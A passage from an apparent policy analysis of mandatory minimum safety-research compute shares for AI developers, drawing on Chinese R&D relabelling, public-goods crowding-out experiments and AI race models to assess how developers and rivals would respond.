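Chen and colleagues estimate that doubling real research would raise a firm's productivity, its output for given inputs, by 9 percent. That figure scales up the effect of a small increase; their equation gives about 6 percent for an actual doubling. The programme raised productivity by an average of 0.8 percent among firms in the affected range. Someone who calculated the return from reported research, which included relabelled expenses, would get a lower figure and might conclude that Chinese firms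 were bad at research. A government that required safety research and saw few results could likewise give up on it, even though developers had mostly not done the research.

### A reward is not an obligation

InnoCom rewards firms that reach the threshold but does not penalize those that stay below it. Among firms that could have moved up to the threshold, between 50 and 64 percent of the large ones and about 80 percent of the small ones did not. The firms that moved up were 13.5 percent more productive than those that stayed below, and could expand their research at lower cost. A legal minimum would have forced the firms that stayed below to comply too.

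Relabelling would probably have been more common among these reluctant firms. In the model, firms that find real research most expensive to expand relabel the largest share, and a larger reward draws in more of them. With a threshold of 6 percent, lowering the tax rate for qualifying firms from 21 to 10 percent raises the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. A heavy fine for missing a safety floor could similarly increase relabelling, unless the penalty for relabelling were just as heavy.

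The cost of relabelling also rises steeply as the false share of a firm's report grows. To meet a floor of 8 without new research, Middle would have to relabel 3 units, or 38 percent of its report, which is within the range seen among Chinese firms. Low would have to relabel 75 percent. Middle is therefore more likely than Low to comply by relabelling alone, although Low has more to gain from it.

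Audits are easier when there are fewer firms. Chen and colleagues compared InnoCom with an American-style tax credit that any firm could claim. The credit is much cheaper for the government if nobody relabels, but tax officials would have to spread their audits over many more firms. If a quarter of the reported research were still relabelled, the credit would cost more than InnoCom for the same real research, and if relabelling fell to about 14 percent, the two would cost the same. A safety floor would cover only a handful of developers, so auditors could examine each one far more closely than any Chinese tax office could.

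### Work that fits under two headings

A tax inspector who finds a sales trip among a firm's research expenses can reject it. But much of AI developers' work is both safety research and something else, so they can relabel it as safety research without lying.

Training models to follow instructions is the best-known case. Safety researchers developed much of this training to make models do what people intend, but it also made the models much easier to sell. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. If the law counts this training as safety research, every developer with a popular chatbot does a great deal of it, but excluding the training would leave out one of the field's most influential ideas.

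Misuse filters check whether customers are using a model to do harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude judges each conversation right after responding. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger filter had flagged, and 94 percent of the most serious ones, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Inventing the method was research, but running it is a cost of serving customers and grows with their number. A floor measured in compute would also favor less efficient filters. The new method needs little compute because Claude has already processed the conversation. If a developer used it to replace a separate filter, and compute use fell from 3 units to half a unit, the developer's reported safety compute would fall by 2.5 units.

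The filter also improves as the model does, so a developer could argue that training a more capable model is itself research into misuse detection, and it could cite the filter's measured improvement as evidence.

Evaluations are even harder to classify. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, not of its specific capabilities. By that definition, a test of whether a model *can* break into a company network is not a safety evaluation, although regulators care about it a lot. Developers also use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, so they would run many of them even if no law required them.

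Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can be hard to classify because a project's effects may only become clear after it has begun. A team looking for where a model represents deception may discover that a tenth of the model's computation is useless, and removing it would make the model cheaper to run. The project is safety research if auditors classify it by its purpose, but it becomes capability research once the team makes this discovery if they classify it by its effect. Classifying by effect would therefore give the team a reason not to report what it found.

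All this probably makes relabelling easier for AI developers than it was for Chinese manufacturers. The developers also have more to relabel. The median manufacturer's administrative expenses were 5.8 percent of sales, about twice what a large firm needed to qualify. Gan assumes that capability research alone takes 50 percent of a developer's compute, about six times a floor of 8 percent.

The records, however, could be much better. With the logs that Dean and Larsen propose, an auditor could see whether the same person had run the same code last year under another heading, and which other jobs and AI agents each job had started. The logs would give evidence of relabelled compute, as the drop in administrative expenses did of relabelled spending in Chinese accounts, but only if they began before the floor took effect.

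### Counting rules written for other purposes

Two groups have tried to draw these lines, though neither had a safety floor in mind. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that could be used to limit the compute developers spend on making models more capable. They wanted the limit to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies reframed their projects to escape it, and they wanted reasonable experts to mostly agree on what counts.

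The simplest definition that passes these tests counts everything a developer does as capability work. Westover and Sheffield still exclude some work, so that developers can spend the remaining compute on safety, and because giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exclusions for "narrow safety activities", narrow product development, or both.

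Counting doubtful work as capability research suits a cap on such research. Under a floor for safety research, the same rule denies that work credit, which stops relabelling but also penalises honest mixed projects. Without the exclusion for narrow safety work, no research would count towards a floor, and a developer at its cap would have to give up a unit of capability research for every unit of safety research it added.

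Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little compute as negligible. A project that takes half a percent of a developer's compute hardly matters beside capability research at 64 percent, the figure in Dean and Larsen's example, but it is an eighth of the total for safety research at 4 percent. Some good safety research consists of a person reading transcripts and thinking, so a measure based on compute would barely count it.

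Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, address a different problem. Some laws apply only to models whose development took more than a certain amount of money or compute, which gives developers a reason to understate both. The paper proposes counting everything a developer spends on computing and other technical work for a model, including failed versions, but letting the developer leave out work done only to reduce risks to society. That work must not also make the model more capable, and the developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that outsiders can audit.

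Their examples of exempt work include removing images of child abuse from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. The test of whether a model can break into a network would presumably be exempt, although it falls outside Anthropic's definition of a safety evaluation. Interpretability work that made a model cheaper to run would lose its exemption if reducing the running cost counts as making the model more capable.

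Counting everything matters for a floor too, because a developer can raise its safety share by reporting a smaller total. Casper and colleagues point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which put the direct cost of its V3 model at under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose outputs it had used to train V3. If Middle similarly left 37.5 of its 100 units out of the total, its 5 units of safety research would become 8 percent of the remaining 62.5, and it would comply without moving any compute to safety research.

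Casper and colleagues also want separate thresholds for money and compute, since a developer can often substitute one for the other. A safety floor could likewise require a minimum share of each, so that Low could not comply just by running large experiments that need hardly any staff.

Whoever writes the definition will need to prevent developers from quietly changing it. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the EU's AI Office, which has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI since August 2026, must work with definitions of safety that providers partly set. Providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, on which providers would have to disclose what they chose but would remain free to choose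 as they like. Crediting only published research, as proposed, avoids some of the work of separating safety research from other work, but a floor without that condition depends entirely on that separation.

### How the definition changes the result

The three developers' baselines of 2, 5 and 12 units were set as if everyone agreed on what counts as safety research. Suppose Low spends 1 unit on pure research, which only makes models safer, and 1 on mixed research, which also makes them more capable. Middle spends 2 units on pure and 3 on mixed research, and High spends 6 on each. Low, Middle and High also spend 7, 6 and 6 units, respectively, on misuse filters and routine product tests.

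With a floor of 8, the result depends almost entirely on the definition. The table assumes that no developer cuts back to the floor, and that developers who need more pure research take the compute from mixed research first.

| What counts | Low | Middle | High | Total baseline | Measured addition | Real addition to safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety research | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | +15 | +9 |
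| Pure and mixed research | 2 | 5 | 12 | 19 | +9 | +9 |
| Research, filters and product tests | 9 | 11 | 18 | 38 | 0 | 0 |

Under the broad definition, every developer already complies, so the law adds no safety research. It also does very little to prevent cuts to existing research. High could cut its research from 12 units to 2, keep its 6 units of filters and tests, and still comply by reporting 8. If all three developers made similar cuts, the industry's safety research would fall from 19 units to 5 without anyone breaking the law.

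The law looks most effective under the narrow definition, with a measured addition of 15 units. But 6 of those units replace mixed research, so the real addition is only 9. High needs 2 more units of pure research and takes them from its mixed projects, which leaves its total at 12. Low and Middle drop all their mixed research. If High decided that research without legal credit was not worth doing and dropped its other 4 mixed units, the real addition would fall to 5.

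Whether that exchange is a loss depends on the projects. Developers would do much of the mixed research without a law, but product teams want it, so it reaches products quickly. A method that makes a model both safer and faster is more likely to be included in the next release than one that only makes it safer.

Partial credit would soften the trade-off. If a unit of mixed research counted as half a unit, the baselines would be 1.5, 3.5 and 9, and High would comply with a unit to spare. It would not need to drop mixed projects, though it could cut 2 units of them and still meet the floor. Auditors would have to decide only whether a project was mixed, not whether safety was its main purpose. Developers would still argue over every project near the line, but each argument would be about half a unit instead of a whole one.

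Misuse filters probably need their own accounting category. In Dean and Larsen's example, they use as much compute as non-capability research, both before and after the slowdown, so the developer could double its reported share of non-capability research by counting the filters as part of it.

Voluntary promises already depend on what a company counts as safety work. In 2024, OpenAI wrote that its 20 percent compute pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team, and that it was still keeping the pledge. That could be true even though the Superalignment team got so little of the compute, if OpenAI defined safety work broadly enough.

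Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants to make public and plans to let outside evaluators monitor. Figures like these could become the baseline for a later law. A government would have to settle the definition of safety research before collecting them from every developer, because a developer that expects a required minimum has an incentive to count few of its old projects as safety research and many of its new ones.

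## Laboratory experiments with compulsory minimums

Field studies have to estimate what people would do without a required minimum, but a laboratory experimenter can observe it by asking the same person to decide once with the minimum and once without, then paying out one of the two decisions. The participants are mostly students and the sums are small, but the choices they make without a minimum involve real money.

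Many of these experiments test an economic theory in which a required contribution often changes nothing at all.

### Why a required gift can change nothing

A *public good* benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. Published safety research is partly a public good, since every developer can use it.

Suppose two neighbours have 12 coins each and share a park. Each wants to maximise the number of coins they keep multiplied by the total given to the park. Each coin a neighbour gives lowers the amount they keep by one and raises the park's total by one, so they do best to give until the two amounts are equal. Both therefore give 4, which leaves each neighbour with 8 and the park with 8.

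Now the town makes each neighbour pay 3 coins towards the park. Each has 9 coins left, the park has 6, and each voluntarily adds one more. Each again keeps 8 and the park again has 8, because the 6 required coins have replaced 6 voluntary ones. The requirement only stops the neighbours from giving less than 3 coins, which neither wanted to do. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, traces this *neutrality result* to work by Peter Warr in the early 1980s and by Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian in 1986.

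The result fails when the requirement is larger than the voluntary gift. If the town demands 6 coins, each neighbour has to give 2 more than they would like, so the park ends up with 12. In the model from *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), government money has no effect until it has driven private giving to zero.

A floor usually binds some people and not others. Suppose one neighbour has 10 coins and the other 14. Without a rule they give 2 and 6. With a floor of 4, the poorer neighbour must add 2 coins. The richer one could still give 6 but now does best by giving 5, so the total rises from 8 to 9 instead of 10. The richer neighbour gives less because someone else is paying for more of the park, not out of resentment or concern for reputation. A developer like High would behave the same way if it funded safety research only because it wanted the research to exist.

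People may also value the act of giving. *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) calls this *warm glow*. A required payment produces less of it than a voluntary one, so people don't cut their gifts by the full amount they are required to pay. Suppose the two neighbours, with 12 coins each, now try to maximize the product of three numbers: the coins they keep, the total given and their own voluntary gift. Without a rule, each gives 7.2 coins. If the town takes 3 from each, they still give about 5.1 voluntarily, and the total rises from 14.4 to 16.2. The 6 required coins add 1.8 to the total, so crowding out is about 70 percent.

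*Public Goods Voluntary Provision* sketches another exception, for goods where people benefit more from their own contributions than from other people's. This exception probably fits AI developers better than warm glow does. High benefits more from research on its own models than from Low's research on different ones, so it has less reason to cut back when Low does more.

### Seven tokens and a compulsory two

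Andreoni tested the theory on 108 economics students in groups of three. Every round, each student had seven tokens and a table showing what any combination of gifts would pay. If all three gave 3 tokens, each earned 61 cents and nobody could gain by changing their own gift. If all three gave 6, each earned $1.09. But a student whose partners gave 6 could earn $2.10 by giving nothing.

Some students played a version in which 2 of their tokens went to the group automatically. The theory predicts an average of 3 tokens either way. Students gave an average of 2.78 tokens without the requirement and 3.35 with it, counting the compulsory 2. The requirement therefore added 0.57 tokens and displaced 1.43 voluntary ones, so crowding out was 71.5 percent of the compulsory amount. Students kept the same partners for four rounds at a time, and in the last round, when generosity could no longer encourage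 partners to give, crowding out was 84 percent.

Later experiments came closer to the theory. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out when the experimenters imposed the tax. In *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, the data were consistent with complete crowding out in two of three comparisons, but not in the one most like Andreoni's. A 2017 meta-analysis by Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that in experiments a dollar of government support displaced 64 cents of private giving on average, while studies of real donations showed almost no displacement.

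These percentages don't predict how much of a safety floor's gain would disappear. In them, every required token counts as new money, even one from a student who would have given 5 anyway. What people already do counts toward a floor, so its gain should be compared with the increase it forces on those below it. Without the requirement, about 9 percent of the choices in Andreoni's experiment were gifts of 0 and 7 percent were gifts of 1. Raising all of these to 2, and changing nothing else, would have added 0.25 tokens to the average, less than half the actual gain.

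Viewed as a floor, then, the same rule seems to have crowded in a little voluntary giving. Andreoni also ran a version with an explicit floor, in which students started with all seven tokens but had to give at least 2, and the average was again 3.35. Andreoni attributes the extra giving to the rule's guarantee that partners would give something, because generous people dislike being taken advantage of. The effect was mostly gone by the last round with each set of partners, when the gain was 0.32 tokens, compared with the 0.28 that forced increases alone would have produced.

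### Low floors and high floors

In two later experiments, each participant chose how much to give both with and without a compulsory minimum. In *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level*, Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues (2016) put students in Beijing in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Each token given paid 0.6 tokens to every group member, including the giver, so it cost the giver a net 0.4 tokens and earned the group 2.4 in total. The minimum was either 2 or 7 tokens.

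*The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025) reports an experiment in Brno that used a real cause. Each of the 309 participants decided how much of 1,000 Czech crowns (about €40) to spend on cancelling carbon emission permits, first freely and then with required minimums of 100 and 300 crowns. One in ten had their decision carried out.

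The table gives all amounts as percentages of what participants had to divide. The "forced increase" is what a floor would have added if everyone below it had moved up exactly to it and nobody else had changed. The Brno figures cover the 150 participants whose floor was set at random.

| Experiment | Floor | Forced increase | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | 10 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
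| Kocher and colleagues, imposed floor | 10 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Kocher and colleagues, chosen floor | 10 | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Andreoni | 29 | +3.6 | +8.1 |
| Abraham and colleagues | 30 | +8.5 | +7.5 |
| Kocher and colleagues, imposed floor | 35 | +8.5 | +12.4 |
| Kocher and colleagues, chosen floor | 35 | +13.3 | +19.5 |

All three low floors added less than the forced increase, and in Brno the low floor reduced the total. The high floors added about as much as the forced increase or considerably more. Comparing totals also avoids most of the problem of mean reversion, since random ups and downs cancel out across the whole group.

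People who had been giving more than the floor did cut back. In Beijing, students who had given more than 2 tokens cut their average from 10.76 to 9.10 when the floor was 2. When the floor was 7, those who had given more than 7 cut only slightly, from 12.40 to 12.00. In Brno, people above the low floor cut from 439 to 398 crowns, and people above the high floor cut from 552 to 521. These cuts were 7 to 19 percent of what people had given above the floor, far less than the two thirds that India's ten largest givers cut.

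Some of the cuts would have happened without a floor, because people change their minds. To check this, Abraham and colleagues asked another 45 participants to make the same free decision twice. Among the 33 who first gave more than 100 crowns, 24 percent gave less the second time and 15 percent gave more. With the floor of 100, 34 percent gave less and 4 percent gave more. The floor clearly had an effect of its own, but its exact size is uncertain because the comparison group was small.

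One possible reason is that a low floor looks like official advice about how much is normal. Generous participants in Brno expected the others in their group to cut their gifts by about 20 percent under the low floor, but the average gift fell by less than 4 percent. Abraham and colleagues suggest publishing what people actually contribute as soon as a floor takes effect. For AI developers, this would mean a regulator releasing each company's safety share in the first months, before High's managers have guessed what their rivals are doing.

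Pessimism can't be the whole explanation. Kocher and colleagues also had students say how much they would give for every possible average gift by the others, so they didn't have to guess what the others would give. Students still responded less to others' generosity with the floor of 2 than without one. They may have felt that a gift of 5 means less when 2 of the 5 are compulsory.

Publicity did not prevent the cuts either. Participants in Brno knew that the two others in their group would see their photograph next to the amount they had given. Two people are a small audience, but the result is further evidence against relying on disclosure alone to keep High at 12.

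In Brno, letting the group vote on the floor made little difference to how much people above it cut back. Kocher and colleagues found less crowding out when one randomly selected student chose the floor, but they ran that experiment later, possibly with different kinds of students. The kind of floor may matter more than who chooses it. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* compares several rules for groups whose members have unequal resources. The required minimums served as a norm and could raise average contributions, especially when the rate rose with a person's resources. A safety floor could similarly require a larger share from developers with more compute.

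The failure of the low floors also depends on how much people were already giving. In Brno, more than two thirds of participants already gave more than 100 crowns, and most of the rest gave exactly 100. For every crown the floor forced people to add, others were giving 23 crowns above the floor. With a safety floor of 5 units, Low must add 3 units, and High already gives 7 more than the floor. If High cut that excess by 19 percent, it would give 1.3 fewer units, and the total would still rise by 1.7.

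### When a boss sets the minimum

In these experiments, no particular person had decided to distrust the participants. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a minimum that one person imposes on another. One participant, the *agent*, had 120 points and could give some to another, the *principal*, who had none. The principal received two points for each point the agent gave. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the amount up to the agent or require a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Agents said how much they would give with and without the minimum.

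| Available minimum | Average gift if left free | Average gift if the principal imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. A principal facing purely selfish agents should always impose one, because they would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum otherwise. But the lowest minimum, 5 points, cut the average gift by half, the largest drop. The 5 points it forced from selfish agents were far too little to make up for what the generous ones withdrew. With a minimum of 20, the gain from selfish agents nearly offset the loss from generous ones.

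Most agents who reacted badly said they took the principal's decision as a sign of distrust. Part of the reaction may also be a loss of intrinsic motivation, because the decision turned the agent's gift into an obligation. The two explanations have different implications for a law, because any rule can turn a gift into an obligation, even if nobody distrusts the people it covers.

The finding has only partly held up. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. Many agents again gave less when principals controlled them, but their cuts were usually too small to make control significantly harmful overall. FORRT's replication database entry, *The Hidden Costs of Control*, lists this as the only replication and records the outcome as mixed. There appears to be no meta-analysis of control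 experiments. The available results suggest that some people hold back when somebody imposes a minimum on them, but that a low minimum won't usually halve what they give.

### Whether a law provokes the same reaction

A legislature that requires 8 percent from every developer expresses no distrust of High in particular. Kosfeld and Falk tested a similar situation by imposing the minimum of 10 themselves instead of letting the principal choose. Agents gave considerably more than when a principal had chosen the same minimum. In a later experiment on informal agreements between two people, a minimum did no harm when it bound both of them. Both results are encouraging for a minimum that applies equally to all developers.

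Impersonal rules can still cause anger. Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm (2016) ran an experiment with two imaginary vaccinations. The first was compulsory for some participants, and the second was voluntary for everyone. Among people who were already sceptical about vaccines, making the first compulsory reduced uptake of the second by 39 percent. An audit of the first vaccination would have shown perfect compliance. In AI, the second vaccination could be any safety work that doesn't count towards a compulsory minimum, such as careful monitoring.

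Schmelz (2021) reported a survey of about 4,800 people in Germany during the pandemic. Many said they would support a measure more if it was voluntary than if the government enforced it. This reaction was rare for masks but common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app, and people who trusted public institutions were less likely to have it. The responses describe only intentions, but they suggest that developers' reaction to a compulsory minimum for safety research could depend on whether they trust the agency that runs it and how intrusive its audits are.

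The carbon experiment in Brno is perhaps the best evidence on minimums that no person imposes. It had no principal to set the minimum, and half of the participants knew that it would be chosen by chance. Generous people still cut back, but only by about an eighth of the amount they gave above the minimum.

### Students, executives and researchers

Students in these experiments decide alone, within minutes, how much of a small sum to give, whereas executives, team leaders and the finance department argue for months over a developer's safety budget. One offended executive therefore has less influence on that budget than an offended student has on a gift, and customers demand a reliable product regardless of how executives feel. The experiments also leave out competition between developers, which could easily matter more than feelings about a rule.

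A compulsory minimum for safety compute limits the executives who allocate a company's chips, so they are the people most likely to feel distrusted. It may give safety researchers more freedom, because their managers can no longer refuse them that compute. The members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, who said they repeatedly asked for chips they had been promised, would probably not have felt insulted by a law that guaranteed those chips.

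The way managers apply the law could still reduce researchers' motivation. Suppose Low's managers tell a team to use 8 units of compute by December on projects from a list that the auditors have approved. The researchers now have an identifiable principal who has set them a minimum and narrowed their choice of work. They can't reduce the compute, but they can put less thought into how they use it. An auditor would see that the team had used all 8 units, but not that it had come up with fewer ideas and followed up fewer strange results. This risk remains even if AI systems carry out most of the routine work, because the people who choose the questions then direct more compute.

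A law could lower the risk by setting the total and letting researchers choose the projects. But that freedom conflicts with the narrow definitions and detailed checks that make relabelling harder. Chinese firms' tax records suggest that relabelling can account for most of a reported increase, whereas the motivational losses in these experiments are mostly modest. If a regulator can't reduce both problems at once, the checks are probably worth some loss of motivation.

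### What a test on firms would need

There are too few AI developers to run an experiment on whole organizations. In the Brno experiment, the change in people's gifts under the low compulsory minimum had a standard deviation of about 100 crowns. With three participants instead of 102, the average change would have had a standard error of about 60 crowns, larger than the 41-crown cut the experiment was supposed to detect.

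An experiment on teams inside large developers would be more realistic. Companies could randomly require some teams to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety work and exempt comparable teams. If teams varied as much as the participants in Brno did, detecting a cut of the same relative size would take roughly 100 teams with the requirement and 100 without, all starting above the minimum. Several developers would have to take part, and they would need records of their teams' earlier compute use.

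The experiment should include a low and a high minimum, since the laboratory results differ so much between the two. Another group of teams should receive the same number as a recommendation. If these teams also cut back, the number itself is causing the reduction, but if only the teams under compulsion do, the cause is the obligation. Researchers who don't know which group a team was in would have to judge the quality of its work, including safety work that doesn't count toward the requirement.

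Even this would test only how staff respond to their own company's rule. To learn how executives respond to a law, a government could phase in a minimum, covering some medium-sized AI companies a year before others, in random order. Companies covered later would know the rule was coming and might adjust early, so the comparison would probably understate the effect. But before applying the rule to the largest developers, the government would learn whether companies already above the minimum cut back.

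## How rival developers respond to a safety floor

A phased trial would show how companies react to a floor on their own safety spending, but a floor also applies to their competitors. If High fears falling behind Low, a law that makes Low spend more on safety could make it easier for High to keep up its 12 units. High could also get Low's extra research for free, which would give it a reason to do less of its own.

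### When binding Low helps High

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how developers divide compute between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes the same choice for companies with limited resources, which can't spend on safety what they spend on speed.

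A simplified version with two developers shows what a floor does. High and Low each have 100 units of compute, and everything that doesn't go to safety goes to performance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the two developers' total performance compute. Only the winner's model can cause a disaster, and a disaster destroys the prize. If High spends x units on safety and Low spends y units on performance, High wants to maximise

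(100 − x) / (100 − x + y) × Ax / (1 + Ax),

which is its chance of winning multiplied by the chance that its model is safe. A is High's estimate of how far a unit of safety compute goes. With A at about 1.08, High's best choice is 12 units, which it expects to make its model 93 percent safe. Low thinks safety is much easier. It puts A at about 51, so it spends 2 units and expects to be 99 percent safe. By High's estimate, Low's model is only 68 percent safe.

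At 12 units of safety, one more unit would make High's model about 0.60 percent more likely to be safe and High about 0.60 percent less likely to win, so High stops there. A floor of 8 then lowers Low's performance by 6 units. High's next unit of safety would now lower its chance of winning by only 0.58 percent, so its best choice rises to 12.2 units.

That is crowding in, but the effect is very small. It grows if a small lead matters more. If 10 percent more performance compute improved a developer's odds of winning by 61 percent instead of 10, and High again started at 12, the floor would raise High's best choice to 12.8.

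Even this small gain requires Low to take its 6 units from performance. If Low takes them from customers, Low is as fast as before and High has no new reason to slow down. A floor can also make the race closer, here by cutting Low's performance lead over High from 10 units to 4. Jensen and colleagues find that when better performance makes safety much harder, helping a weaker rival catch up leads developers to cut corners. In the simple example, High would cut its safety spending slightly if either developer's model could cause the disaster and High's loss from it were more than about six times the prize.

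Other models give more support for binding the laggards. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that the most reckless player alone determines which levels of dangerous activity can last. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too (summarised in UChicago Harris, 2026). A law that binds Low makes that commitment for it, and makes it very credible. The same work suggests why a developer might race while lobbying for regulation. The developer expects to suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it races, but it would prefer a rule that slowed everyone.

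How rivals respond may also depend on how many developers are competing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends the earlier single-developer model to rivals competing for a commercial prize. In this model, when one developer puts slightly less compute into capability research, its rivals slow down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each developer gets without winning, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, this is always true. With three, the prize must be more than 3 times that amount, and with four, more than 8 times. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up. Examples with only two developers, like the one above, may therefore be too optimistic.

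Rivals respond better when a developer restrains itself more, at least when there are three developers. If one cuts capability research from 50 percent of its compute to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent.

### When developers turn safety into speed

Gan also raises the safety share of all three developers at once. The developers respond by doing more capability research, because a safer model makes fast development less dangerous.

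| Required safety share | Capability research | Left for customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% |

By interpolation from Gan's other results, a 25 percent share would have cut the probability to roughly 46 percent if capability research had stayed at 50 percent. The developers cancel about a quarter of that improvement by racing faster. All of the required safety research is real and additional, so an auditor who counted safety compute would miss this loss.

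The last row also shows a weakness of the model. Developers with a 25 percent safety share serve no customers, because Gan leaves customer revenue out of their aims. Real developers need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less. The AI Futures Project's proposed minimum for customers would also prevent the problem.

The model can't show a ceiling effect either, because Gan fixes the safety share and lets developers choose only their speed. It is more useful for comparing a safety floor with a speed limit. If a common rule slowed all three developers by at most 12 months and left the safety share at 5 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 47 percent, lower than with a 25 percent floor and no speed limit. Both probabilities depend on the assumed starting point of 75 percent.

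### Research that rivals can use

So far we have assumed that Low's safety research protects only Low's model. In practice, developers read each other's papers, so one developer's research can also make its rivals' models safer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists these spillovers, along with high upfront costs, among the reasons frontier developers do too little safety research.

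A floor makes Low do more safety research, which gives High more research to use. Suppose half of Low's research is as useful to High as High's own. Before the floor, High has 12 units of its own and 1 from Low. Afterwards, Low does 8 units, which are worth 4 to High. The table shows High's best choice, with A adjusted in each case so that High starts at 12 units of its own.

| Value of a performance lead | High can't use Low's research | High can use half of it |
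|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.2 | 9.5 |
| Large | 12.8 | 10.6 |

The spillover easily outweighs the benefit of a slower rival. When a lead is worth little, High starts to cut its safety spending once it can use more than about 3 percent of Low's research. When a lead is worth a lot, that threshold rises to about 18 percent. Total safety spending still rises in all four cases, because Low adds 6 units and High cuts at most 2.5.

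High's cut is also less harmful than it looks. High can now use 13.5 units, 9.5 of its own and 4 borrowed, up from 13. Some of the work it drops may have duplicated Low's. The Indian companies' cuts were a different kind of crowding out, because a gift to one school did not make another school less necessary. An evaluator who saw only High's spending could not tell which kind had occurred.

A rule that credits only published research would increase the spillover, spreading useful findings but giving High more reason to wait for other developers' work. Low's most useful research is also the most likely to reduce High's spending. If Low fills its quota with studies of old, cheap models, High will have little to borrow and will barely cut its own research, but the extra studies will do little good.

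By contrast, if every developer published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. If a safety floor brought some capability research into the open, as the AI Futures Project expects, it would move developers slightly towards that outcome. Gan warns that publication delays and private research would bring back part of the race, and that foreign rivals could also read the findings.

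### A minimum on the wrong company

The most pessimistic result concerns companies in the same supply chain. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* models a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its model for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The order of moves is important:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the adapting company or both.
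2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how safe to make its model.
4. The adapting company makes the product safer still, or gives up, in which case neither earns anything.

Revenue is proportional to the product's final safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue evenly and there is no regulation, the developer provides 0.25 units of safety and the adapting company adds another 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. Each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

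Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49 but asks nothing of the developer. The developer knows the adapting company will do all the safety work as long as it doesn't lose money, so the developer cuts its own contribution to zero and its profit rises to 0.245. The adapting company provides the whole 0.49 and barely breaks even, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

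A lower minimum can do more damage. At 0.4, the developer still gains by contributing nothing, and safety falls by a fifth. A minimum backfires only if it is below the level the companies would have reached anyway and the developer earns more by leaving the work to its partner. With an even split, both conditions hold for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by contributing nothing, so the minimum has no effect. The paper proves that such a range exists for every split that gives both companies a share. In the numerical results, the range is wider when the developer's share is larger.

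A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. Nor can a minimum on the developer alone. If the developer must provide 0.3, the adapting company still adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.55. The best result in the example comes from binding both companies, with a minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product. Safety then doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies already wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so too.

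In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, who built the model with Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, compares the problem to a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but sets no requirements for their suppliers. The suppliers can then relax their own checks.

This model covers how safe a product is, not how much research a company does. A required safety share for frontier developers would bind the company at the top of the chain, so the backfiring result doesn't apply to it directly, though it does apply to the phased trial. If the government first covers medium-sized companies that build their products on High's models, High could leave more of the safety work to them. The first group should therefore be companies that train their own models.

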